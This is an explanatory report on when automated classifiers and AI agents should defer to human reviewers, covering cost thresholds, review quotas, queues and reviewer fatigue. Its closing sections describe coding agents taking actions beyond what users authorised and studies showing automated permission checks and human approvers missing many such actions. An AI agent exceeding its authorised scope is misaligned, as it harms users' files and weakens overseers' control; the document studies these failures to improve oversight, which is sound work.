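A learned rule can improve on the machine's own confidence only if there is some further pattern to learn. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies systems that pass difficult cases from one model to another, and notes that a learned rule may end up doing the same as a confidence cutoff if the second model's outputs are hard to predict. The same should be true when a human reviewer's mistakes follow no pattern.

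Yu and colleagues compared simple and learned rules on the same classifier, which used weather and river-flow records to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles was above 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. The data covered August to November from 1996 to 2024. They trained the classifier on 1,086 days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested it on 1,208 later days, on which it was right 92.7% of the time. A review cost 1, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100.

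The learned risk model estimated the chance that the classifier was wrong. It used the classifier's confidence, the disagreement among the classifier's component models, how far the day's conditions were from the training data, and several other signals. The table shows the average daily cost with perfect reviewers.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
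| Learned risk model | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Automatic decisions with a threshold based on costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Reviewing every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| Two post-hoc deferral methods | Not given | 1.048 and 1.310 |

Chow's rule, the simplest method, cost the least, at 30% less than the best automatic policy. The learned risk model cost only 5% less than that policy, and both deferral methods cost more than sending every day to a person. The learned model was slightly better than confidence alone at telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers. Given a random wrong prediction and a random right one, it assigned the wrong one the higher risk 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence. But on days predicted to be cool, the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%, and the model had learned from only about 98 errors.

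The learned model's review rate rose from 1.7% to 44.0% as Yu and colleagues raised the penalty for missing a warm day from 1 to 100, and it was also 44.0% at a penalty of 500. At a penalty of 1, reviewing a day predicted to be cool is never worthwhile, so the 1.7% must all have been days predicted to be warm. The increase came from days predicted to be cool. About 45% of the test days were cool, so at a review rate of 44.0% the system was probably sending nearly all the days predicted to be cool to a person.

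When the cost of a miss was set at 5, the learned system cost slightly more than the classifier alone (0.275 against 0.268). At 100, the learned system cost 78% less, but most of that saving disappears if the classifier uses a better threshold, as the table shows.

The learned model did better with some other classifiers. Of the thirteen tested, including the main one, it beat Chow's rule on six. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, it cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Most of this benefit seems to come from recalibration. Yu and colleagues built a simpler corrector that used only the classifier's prediction and confidence, and its average cost across twelve classifiers was about the same as the full model's. A firm with poorly calibrated probabilities should probably try correcting them first.

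Chow's rule did badly at ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to a person and was never the cheapest policy. A check for unfamiliar conditions flagged every day at every station, so reviewers handled every day, at a cost of 1 a day. This was the cheapest policy at eight stations, and one of the deferral methods was cheapest at the other two. Reviewing everything worked because the simulated reviewers were unlimited and made no mistakes.

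These results come from a single, fairly easy task, on which a model that knew only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the classifier. The test also put learning to defer at a disadvantage. The two deferral methods were adapted from Mozannar and Sontag's and from Verma and Nalisnick's, which were designed to train the classifier too, but here the classifier stayed fixed. Both methods learned from simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time regardless of the case, so there was no pattern of human strengths and weaknesses to find. The study is good evidence that learning to defer can be worse than useless without such a pattern, but it provides little evidence about how much the method gains when some reviewers are, for example, much better at spotting forged documents.

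### When joint training helps, and when nobody is there

The case for training the model together with the handover rule is strongest when the model is simple or data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, in which the expert handles the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained on everyone has to use one line for both groups and may fit neither. With joint training, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the model can fit the smaller one well.

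In 200 artificial data sets of this kind, joint training made the combined system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the parts separately. On CIFAR-10, with an artificial expert and only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training 62.3%. With all the training images, the average gain was about one point, and joint training made little difference on a set of offensive tweets. Large models trained on plenty of data therefore probably gain less from it.

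A more accurate system can also send more cases to human review. In a test based on real people's answers to the CIFAR-10 photographs, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate training reached 95.1%. But the jointly trained system sent 48% of the photographs to a person, while the separately trained system sent 21%, so joint training used about 23 extra reviews for each error it prevented. The comparison did not count the cost of reviews. If a review costs more than about 1/23 as much as an error, separate training was the better choice in this test.

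Alves and colleagues object that a jointly trained model performs worst on the cases it was meant to hand over. If reviewers are ill or on strike, the model has to decide those cases itself. On the artificial data sets, the benefit of joint training was closely tied to this weakness, since the 6.4-point gain appeared only with a setting under which the model learned nothing from cases the expert had decided correctly. With the other settings tried, joint training did no better than separate training.

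In the worked example, a model trained on all cases can decide the 1,800 reviewed cases without reviewers, at an expected cost of $32,200 a day. Suppose a jointly trained model sends the same 1,800 cases to review but cannot distinguish the three groups. About 13.6% of the cases are bad, so without reviewers the model's cheapest choice is to approve them all, at a cost of $49,000 a day.

Madras and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the handover decision doesn't influence how the predictor learns, so the predictor stays good on its own. Post-hoc methods avoid the problem because they leave the model unchanged. Joint training can still be worthwhile if it saves enough on days when reviewers are available. If the firm has no reviewers on one day in 50, the jointly trained system loses an extra $16,800 on that day, so it has to save at least $343 on each of the other 49 to make up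 for it.

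## When there are more cases than reviewers can handle

In the worked example, 1,800 cases a day are worth reviewing. A reviewer who takes six minutes a case and spends 80% of an eight-hour day reviewing gets through 64 cases, so the firm would need about 28 reviewers. Suppose it has only enough reviewers for 600 cases a day. The firm's figures are again invented, and its reviewers make no mistakes unless stated otherwise.

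### Ranking cases under a quota

The firm should use its 600 reviews where they save the most money. A review avoids an expected loss of $30 at p = 0.15, $24 at p = 0.40 and $10 at p = 0.05. The firm reviews all 500 cases at p = 0.15 and 100 of the 300 at p = 0.40, and decides the rest automatically. Its expected cost is $34,600 a day, compared with $49,000 without reviewers and $25,800 with enough reviewers for all 1,800 cases.

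Muric and Minton show that when both errors cost the same, a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases with p closest to 0.5. This firm's errors have different costs, so that order would lose it money. Reviewing the 300 cases at p = 0.40 first would leave room for only 300 of the cases at p = 0.15, which would cost an extra $1,200 a day. With 1,000 reviews, the firm would also lose $1,200 a day, because the 200 cases at p = 0.90, where a review costs more than it saves, would displace 200 cases at p = 0.05.

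A quota is a maximum, and the firm should leave part of it unused if the remaining cases aren't worth reviewing. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) tested a rule that gives people the cases where the model's loss is highest relative to theirs, up to a set share of all cases. With the limit at 100%, people decided almost every case in a hate-speech dataset. In a galaxy-image dataset, the rule still left some cases to the model, which suggests that people were less accurate than the model on those.

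The firm can measure reviewers' capacity by the number of reviews only if all reviews take about the same time. Otherwise, it should rank cases by the saving per minute of reviewers' time. If each case at p = 0.15 took 15 minutes to review instead of six, the review would avoid $2 of loss per minute. A six-minute review at p = 0.40 avoids $4 per minute, so the cases at p = 0.40 should go first, even though each saves less in total.

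### What one more review is worth

The shadow price is the net saving from one more review. With 600 reviews a day, the next one would go to another case at p = 0.40, where it would avoid an expected loss of $24 and cost $5, so the shadow price is $19. With 1,000 reviews a day, the next one would go to a case at p = 0.05, and the shadow price falls to $5.

| Reviews available a day | Next case to review | Shadow price, perfect reviewers | Shadow price, reviewers who make mistakes |
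|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | p = 0.15 | $25.00 | $20.30 |
| 600 | p = 0.40 | $19.00 | $9.80 |
| 1,000 | p = 0.05 | $5.00 | $2.10 |
| 1,800 | None worth reviewing | $0 | $0 |

The last column uses the error rates from earlier sections, where reviewers approve 10% of bad cases and deny 5% of good ones. Their mistakes cut the shadow price at 600 reviews by almost half, so a firm that assumed perfect reviewers would overestimate the benefit of hiring more reviewers.

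The $5 direct cost already covers a reviewer's pay and overheads, which come to $320 a day. At a quota of 600, one more reviewer adds 64 × $19 = $1,216 a day after that cost, or $627 if the reviewers make mistakes. At a quota of 1,000, the gain falls to $320 a day, or $134 with mistakes. The firm should keep hiring until the shadow price reaches zero, provided the extra cases keep coming and it can find reviewers at the same cost.

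This calculation works for one or two new reviewers but not for a large group, because the shadow price falls as capacity grows. Ten new reviewers would add 640 reviews a day. The first 200 would go to cases at p = 0.40 and save $19 each, and the other 440 would save $5 each, for a total of $6,000. Multiplying all 640 reviews by $19 would give $12,160, about twice the actual saving.

The same figures help with decisions other than hiring. If an outside agency offered reviews at $15 each, the firm should buy 200 a day for the remaining cases at p = 0.40, where each review avoids a $24 loss, and none for the cases at p = 0.05. Software that cut a review from six minutes to five would let the present staff handle 720 cases a day instead of 600, and the extra 120 reviews would avoid $2,880 of losses a day. Telling reviewers to hurry would also let them handle more cases, but it would probably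 raise their error rate.

A firm that must answer within minutes can't rank a day's cases, because it has to decide before they have all arrived. It can instead add the $19 shadow price to the direct cost and treat the total, $24, as the price of a review. The review band then runs from p = 0.12 to p = 0.40, and the firm can apply it to each case on arrival. This works as long as later days resemble the one on which the firm calculated the shadow price.

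### Reviewers with different skills and limits

When reviewers have different skills, sending each case to the best available person can waste the best reviewers' time. Suppose a senior and a junior reviewer each have time for one more case. On the first case, the senior would avoid an expected loss of $28 and the junior $25. On the second, the senior would avoid $23 and the junior $8. If the first case goes to the senior, the junior gets the second, and together they avoid an expected loss of $36. Swapping the cases raises that to $48.

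DeCCaF, the system Alves and colleagues built to find such swaps, has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and the team-wide error model described earlier estimates how likely each reviewer is to decide it correctly. The assignment step then takes a batch of cases, such as a day's worth, and assigns each one to automatic approval, automatic denial or a particular reviewer.

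The assignment step looks for the way of assigning cases that maximises the sum of the estimated probabilities that each decision is right. Every case must have exactly one decider, and every reviewer gets a number of cases fixed in advance. The number of possible assignments grows exponentially with the size of the batch, so DeCCaF uses a general-purpose optimisation program with a time limit. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement after 60 seconds. The limits on reviewers' caseloads enter only at this step, so if a reviewer is ill, the firm changes one number without retraining anything.

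Training takes costs into account by giving more weight to more expensive mistakes. A firm that can estimate the expected cost of each possible decision could have the program minimise the total cost directly. This would bring the assignment closer to the ranking by saving described above.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated fraud analysts and one classifier split the flagged ones roughly equally. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application. The error model learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst.

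The table shows the average weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, with a wrong approval counted as 1. The earlier method extends Verma and Nalisnick's approach to several experts. It sends each case to the expert most likely to be right, or to the next best if that person can't take more cases.

| Good applications flagged | One wrong approval costs as much as | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
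|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 wrong denials | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 wrong denials | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 3.5 wrong denials | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 wrong denials | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 wrong denials | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 wrong denials | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report that the cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average, which is consistent with a comparison against the earlier method. Compared with random assignment, the saving ranges from about 1% to 19%. In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, too few to tell which is better. When a wrong approval cost 88 times as much as a wrong denial, the error model did worse than chance at telling an analyst's right decisions from wrong ones. Any saving in that setting must come mostly from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier.

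The analysts' mistakes followed a formula based on the application's details, so the error model had a pattern to learn. Real analysts may be less regular, so a real team is unlikely to match the 8.4% result exactly. The test shows that assigning a whole batch together can work better than filling the best analysts' workloads first, with the same staff and number of reviews.

The method may give a very good reviewer the hardest cases, which can make that reviewer look worse than colleagues who get easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare reviewers fairly.

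### Queues and changing staff levels

Posts and payments arrive all day, and the number of reviewers at work changes from hour to hour. Cases that arrive at a busy time can wait for a quieter one, so the limit on reviews creates a queue, and each case added to it delays others.

Lykouris and Weng study this problem for a social media platform. In their model, each post has a type, which is the only information the automated system has about it, and a lifetime during which people view it. The system immediately keeps or removes the post, and its decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. Without a review, the platform has an expected loss in each period of the post's lifetime, because some posts of that type are harmful and others are not. A prompt review avoids nearly all of this loss, while a review after the post's lifetime avoids none.

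Their rule, called BACID, compares the loss that a review could avoid with the congestion it would add. It measures congestion by the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system sends a post to review if

β × (expected loss over the post's lifetime without review) ≥ number of similar posts waiting

where β is a weight that sets how much avoided loss justifies one more post in the queue. The standard value is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle that type, and takes its oldest post.

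For example, one of the paper's simulations has two types of post, each with a lifetime of 500 periods. About 16% of the first type and 54% of the second are harmful. With the standard β, the rule sends a post of the first type to review only if no more than one post of that type is waiting, while the limit for the second type is five. These limits stay the same at all times, but the share of posts sent to review rises and falls with the number of reviewers, because the queues empty faster when more of them are working.

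A fixed threshold can't adjust in this way. The simulation alternates between 4,000 periods with nine reviewers and 1,000 with two. Nine reviewers finish an average of 0.45 reviews per period, and two finish 0.10. Suppose the platform always reviews the evenly split type, which arrives at a rate of 0.40 per period. Nine reviewers can keep up with this, but during the 1,000 periods with only two, the queue grows by about 300 posts. When the nine return, they shorten it by only 0.05 posts per period, so they would need 6,000 periods to clear it. They have only 4,000, so the backlog grows from one cycle to the next. Even after the first shortage, the last post in the queue waits more than 600 periods, and by then its lifetime is over.

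If the platform instead reviews only the usually harmless type, which arrives at a rate of 0.20 per period, two reviewers fall about 100 posts behind, but the nine who return clear that backlog in about 400 periods. After that they are often idle, and they do only the less valuable reviews. Lykouris and Weng also tried a policy that was given the arrival rates and staffing in every period and adjusted the share of posts it sent to review, but did not use the actual queue length. It still lost much more than BACID, whose loss stayed close to that of an ideal system in which reviews cause no delay.

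Reviewing nothing and reviewing everything both fail, even when staffing is constant. Suppose one post arrives per period and the reviewer finishes a review in half of them. Without any review, the platform bears the whole avoidable loss on every post. If it sends every post to review, the queue grows by half a post per period until most reviews come too late, and the platform still bears at least two thirds of the loss. It would bear only half if it sent half the posts to review and never kept them waiting.

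Lykouris and Weng prove that the extra loss from these extreme policies can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime, while BACID's grows only with the square root of that lifetime. In general, no fixed policy without randomness can improve on square-root growth. The result covers arrivals and staffing that vary over time, and BACID needs no forecast of either. But it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the platform knows how long people will keep viewing a post.

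### A price that rises with the queue

BACID counts waiting posts, and its weight β has no obvious value in dollars. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) gives a rule that includes the cost of waiting. In its setting, a language model answers questions and can pass each one to a queue for human experts. The system should ask for a review when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the direct cost of the review plus the increase in future costs from a longer queue.

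Suppose a waiting case costs the firm $0.50 per period, and a small review team has a 50% chance of finishing one review in each period. A review then takes two periods on average. The tenth case in line can expect to wait 20 periods, at a cost of $10. The general formula for clearing a line of b cases, with waiting cost w per period and a chance μ of finishing a review in each period, is

w × b(b + 1)/(2μ)

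This gives $55 for ten cases and $45 for nine, so the tenth adds $10. With these figures, each place further back in line raises the price of a review by $1. The table combines this with the $5 direct cost and the firm's error costs.

| Place in line | Added waiting cost | Total price of a review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $6 | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 10 | $10 | $15 | 0.075 to 0.625 |
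| 20 | $20 | $25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 29 | $29 | $34 | Empty |

A case at p = 0.05, where review avoids a $10 loss, should join the queue only if it would be fourth or better. A case at p = 0.40 should join up to 18th place, and one at p = 0.15 up to 24th. No case should join in 29th place, because even the most valuable review avoids a loss of only $33.33.

These are upper limits, because the $10 covers only the time needed to clear the current queue. New cases will keep arriving, and each will either wait longer behind the tenth case or go without a review it would otherwise have had. Saketos and colleagues include this effect by calculating backwards from the end of a fixed period for every possible queue length. They prove that the price of a review never falls as the queue gets longer.

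The added waiting cost, like the shadow price under a quota, is the value of what other cases lose when this one takes up a reviewer's time. But the firm can tell from the queue how scarce reviewers are at the moment, so it doesn't have to rely on last month's average.

Waiting costs can lower the review threshold considerably. In the paper's main tests, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting question 0.03 per period, and the experts finish a review in 35% of periods. If waiting were free, any answer less than 75% likely to be right would be worth reviewing. By the paper's formulas, the threshold is at most 69% when the queue is empty and at most 9% when seven questions are waiting.

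Saketos and colleagues used medical exam questions to compare their method, which accounts for the queue, with one that ignores it. Their method performed far better when reviews were slow. The two performed equally well when the experts finished every review before the next question arrived. Saketos and colleagues' method and a version of BACID can also learn unknown error rates from completed reviews.

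The method needs more information than BACID does, including estimates of how often each kind of case arrives and how fast reviewers work. It also assumes that reviewers are always right and take no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. If doubtful cases take longer to review, the rule sets the price of sending them to a person too low.

### One person and several AI agents

The reviewer may also be a single user running several AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack a fact needed to finish a task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. The user supplies the fact instead of approving or denying an action, but the agents still compete for the user's attention. Some companies already manage such shortages manually. According to Wang and colleagues, when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable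 can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents call in a person.

In the model, an agent can search its records for the fact, work on other parts of the task, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that has asked can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. There is a cost for each period a task remains unfinished and for each search, question and answer.

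The obvious approach is to give each question a score based on its urgency and on the agent's chance of finding the answer alone, and to have the person answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. Their example has three tasks:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
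| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, and one search is enough to show whether the answer is in the records. If only A and B are open, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. That search fails 90% of the time and B's delay cost is 1 per period, so the expected delay cost is 0.9. If the person answered B first, A's agent would search instead, with a 25% chance of failure and a delay cost of 4 per period, so the expected delay cost would be 1.

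Adding C reverses the order. If the person answers A first, B will probably still need an answer in the next period, and C has to wait behind it. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, and the person can turn to C at once. The total expected cost is 7.36 with B first and 7.65 with A first. A and B haven't changed, so a score calculated from each task alone can't rank A above B with two tasks open and below B with three.

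An exact solution has to consider every combination of tasks, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving the problem for each task alone and for each pair. The pairwise price of attention is the extra cost of having two tasks share one person instead of having one each. In the simplest case, neither task's agent can find its answer without the person, and neither has other work to do. The less urgent task then waits one extra turn, and the price is that task's cost of delay divided by the chance that the person is available in a given period. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the price is 1/0.5 = 2.

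In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate adds up the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all pairs, and it is exact when at most two questions are open. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy never costs more than twice the minimum when no search can succeed, so that every question needs the person.

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and within 1.9% in the worst case. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

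Most of this gain comes from making good decisions on each task, not from the pairwise price. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that makes the best decision for each task alone and ignores the competition for attention, and the pairwise policy cost only 1.1% less on average. The price matters more when more agents share the person. In a separate simulation, the saving over the policy without the price rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A user with three or four agents therefore gains mainly from agents that sensibly weigh searching against asking, and central coordination becomes worthwhile with dozens of agents.

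A further test used language-model agents on purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a script standing in for the person who answers their questions. When the script was available in a quarter of periods and searches were expensive, the pairwise price reduced costs by an average of 11%. The saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks, though the model predicted 9%. When the script was always available, the saving was 2% or less. The script always gave the right answer, and the agents made no errors on documents designed for the test, so the results concern the timing of questions and not their quality.

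The study also gives a reason not to judge agents by how rarely they ask. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits for a reply, so it may do better to search first. An agent with other work can ask at once and carry on. In one of the paper's examples, adding one period of other work raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking immediately is still the best policy. It is more useful for a manager to compare what each answer saves with its effect on everyone else in the queue.

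### What happens to cases nobody reaches

Any limit on reviews leaves out some cases that deserve one. These cases can wait, or the system can approve or deny them by default. With 600 reviews a day, the firm in the worked example leaves 200 of the cases at p = 0.40 and all 1,000 at p = 0.05 unreviewed. The cheapest automatic decision is to deny the first group and approve the second.

| Treatment of the 1,200 unreviewed cases | Expected cost of these cases | Firm's total cost a day |
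|---|---|---|
| Cheaper automatic decision for each | $14,800 | $34,600 |
| Approve all | $26,000 | $45,800 |
| Deny all | $42,800 | $62,600 |

A firm with no reviewers would spend $49,000. A firm that sends 1,800 cases to review, has time for only the best 600 and denies the rest by default would spend more. Most of the loss comes from denying the cases at p = 0.05, where 95% of the people turned away are good customers and approval was already the cheaper decision based on the model's estimates.

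The cost of a blanket default depends on the ratio of A to D. In the fraud test by Alves and colleagues, when a wrong approval cost 88 times as much as a wrong denial, denying every flagged application cost about the same as letting the classifier decide. When a wrong approval cost only 3.5 times as much and the system flagged 15% of good applications, denying every flagged application cost 3.8 times as much as using the classifier.

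Waiting helps only if the shortage is temporary. The firm receives 1,800 cases worth reviewing every day and can handle 600, so holding the rest would add 1,200 to the backlog daily. After five days, the backlog would be 6,000 cases, or ten days' work. If reviewers are ill today but will have time to spare tomorrow, holding a case makes sense when the delay costs less than the review would save, which is $5 for a case at p = 0.05 and $19 for one at p = 0.40.

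A waiting case also needs a provisional outcome. Waiting for a loan decision amounts to a temporary denial, because the applicant doesn't have the money yet, while a card payment in Stripe's review queue is temporarily approved. Lykouris and Weng let the automated decision stand in the meantime, so a post that is likely to be harmful stays hidden unless a reviewer restores it. This keeps the expected loss per period as low as the model's information allows, but a post that is never reviewed keeps its provisional outcome permanently.

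The queue therefore needs a limit, and the system needs a way to decide cases that arrive when it is full. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the queue holds a fixed number of questions, and when it is full the system gives the language model's answer without review. The equivalent in an approve-or-deny system is to automatically approve or deny the case, whichever costs less. Approving every case that doesn't fit in the queue is riskier when applicants can affect its length. A fraudster could fill the queue with hundreds of doubtful applications and get later ones approved without review.

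For an AI agent waiting for permission, denial is often the less harmful default, since a wrong denial usually causes only a delay. The delay also matters less if the agent has other work. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a question stays open while the agent continues with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, so no time is lost until that work runs out.

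## How workload affects the quality of review

The calculations so far use fixed error rates for reviewers, however many cases they handle. In practice, the review policy affects those error rates. Reviewers with more cases have less time for each, and after approving many harmless cases in a row, they may stop looking closely. Sending one more case to review can therefore lower the quality of the other reviews and delay them.

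### Tired reviewers in the worked example

In the worked example, with its invented figures, reviewers approve 10% of the bad cases they see and deny 5% of the good ones. Suppose a heavy workload raises the share of bad cases they approve to 50% and leaves the share of good cases they deny unchanged. The price of a review, which includes the $5 direct cost and the cost of these mistakes, rises from 7 + 18p dollars to 7 + 98p. The review band narrows to values of p between about 0.069 and 0.239. Only the 500 cases at p = 0.15 are still worth reviewing, so the review rate should fall from 18% to 5%.

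| Bad cases caught | Price of a review | Review band | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 + 18p | 0.038 to 0.569 | 18% |
| 78% | 7 + 42p | 0.044 to 0.402 | 18% |
| 66% | 7 + 66p | 0.052 to 0.311 | 5% |
| 50% | 7 + 98p | 0.069 to 0.239 | 5% |
| 13.6% | 7 + 170.8p | Empty | 0% |

The band disappears once reviewers catch less than 20% of bad cases. But review can lose money well before that if the firm doesn't notice the decline. If reviewers catch half of the bad cases and the firm still sends them all 1,800 cases, its expected cost is $53,410 a day, compared with $49,000 if it had no reviewers. Reviewing only the 500 cases at p = 0.15 would cut the cost to $44,850.

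The error rate changes with the number of reviews, so a firm can't find the right number from its current error rate alone. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of bad cases when they handle 800 a day and 30% when they handle 1,800. They do other work in any spare time, so each review costs $5 at either volume. If the 1,000 added cases each have p = 0.05, reviewing one costs $9.90 even at the higher error rate, slightly less than the $10 expected cost of approving it. Reviewing all 1,000 therefore saves $100 a day on those cases, but it also makes the reviewers worse at the other 800, which costs the firm another $7,800 a day. The firm should approve the 1,000 cases without review.

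### People and dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check the actions of a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

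Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so blocking every command that either the testers or the automated check refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

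Fatigue within the session explains only part of this result, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts at work, or they may not have understood the commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the fall reflects that difference rather than fatigue.

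The setting probably lowered the human figure too, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used commands that were clearly dangerous. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts wear people down, but he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

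Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users in the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and are easier to understand. Some of these rejections must also be about the design of the software rather than safety.

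### When the automated check hands back control

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approvals, the kind of review the testers did badly. People may read these requests more carefully because they follow a clear sign of trouble, but the experiment didn't test this.

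How often the rule interrupts people needlessly depends on the share of harmless actions the check blocks. Anthropic has reported a rate of 0.4% in real use. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty mistaken blocks. If the check blocked 37% of harmless actions, as it did in one independent test, any three harmless actions in a row would have about a 5% chance of triggering the rule, assuming each mistake was independent of the others.

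That test and an earlier one give a much less favourable picture of the automated check. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits. A user might ask the agent to clean up old files without making clear which ones it may delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that the check doesn't cover edits to files within the project, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did cover, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% in real use.

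In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The checks in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions, respectively.

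Most of these misses come from missing information. In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule the agent broke was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating, for example, whose files the agent could delete. On the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell to 8%, from 67% in a repeat of the original test, and the share of authorised actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so ordinary instructions would probably help less.

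These results are consistent with the 89%, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a harmless-looking one aimed at the wrong person's files. Users often know whose files they meant, so they might do better than the automated check on vague requests, but neither study compared the two. For now, the case for replacing people with an automated check is strongest for commands that are dangerous whatever the user wanted.

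### Habit or earned trust

A higher approval rate can also mean that reviewers have learned to trust a system that deserves it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of habit in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers worked on public software projects, and each had reviewed at least ten of the agents' proposed changes.

Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which reviewers asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth of the reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

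The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so the fall in comments is only weak evidence of carelessness.

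The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so reviewers may not have spent longer reading. To detect hurried reviews, a firm has to measure how long each case is open on the reviewer's screen, and preferably whether the decision was right.

### Time pressure without fatigue

A laboratory experiment can separate the effects of time pressure and a long day. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) asked people to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. In each two-minute round, participants received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, looked up details such as speed and altitude, and followed a decision tree. They could rest between rounds, so the results mainly reflect the number of objects per round.

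A participant who followed the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. In a simple model, participants have time for ten objects and the computer labels the rest at random, as it did with unfinished objects in the experiment. With 15 objects, this model gives a catch rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The measured rates were within ten percentage points of the model's.

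At that load, a person is no better than the experiment's automated system, which caught 81% and wrongly flagged 18%. But much of the decline comes from the random labels given to unfinished cases rather than from poorer judgement. An approve-or-deny system could use its own best decision for those cases instead, which would make overload less harmful.

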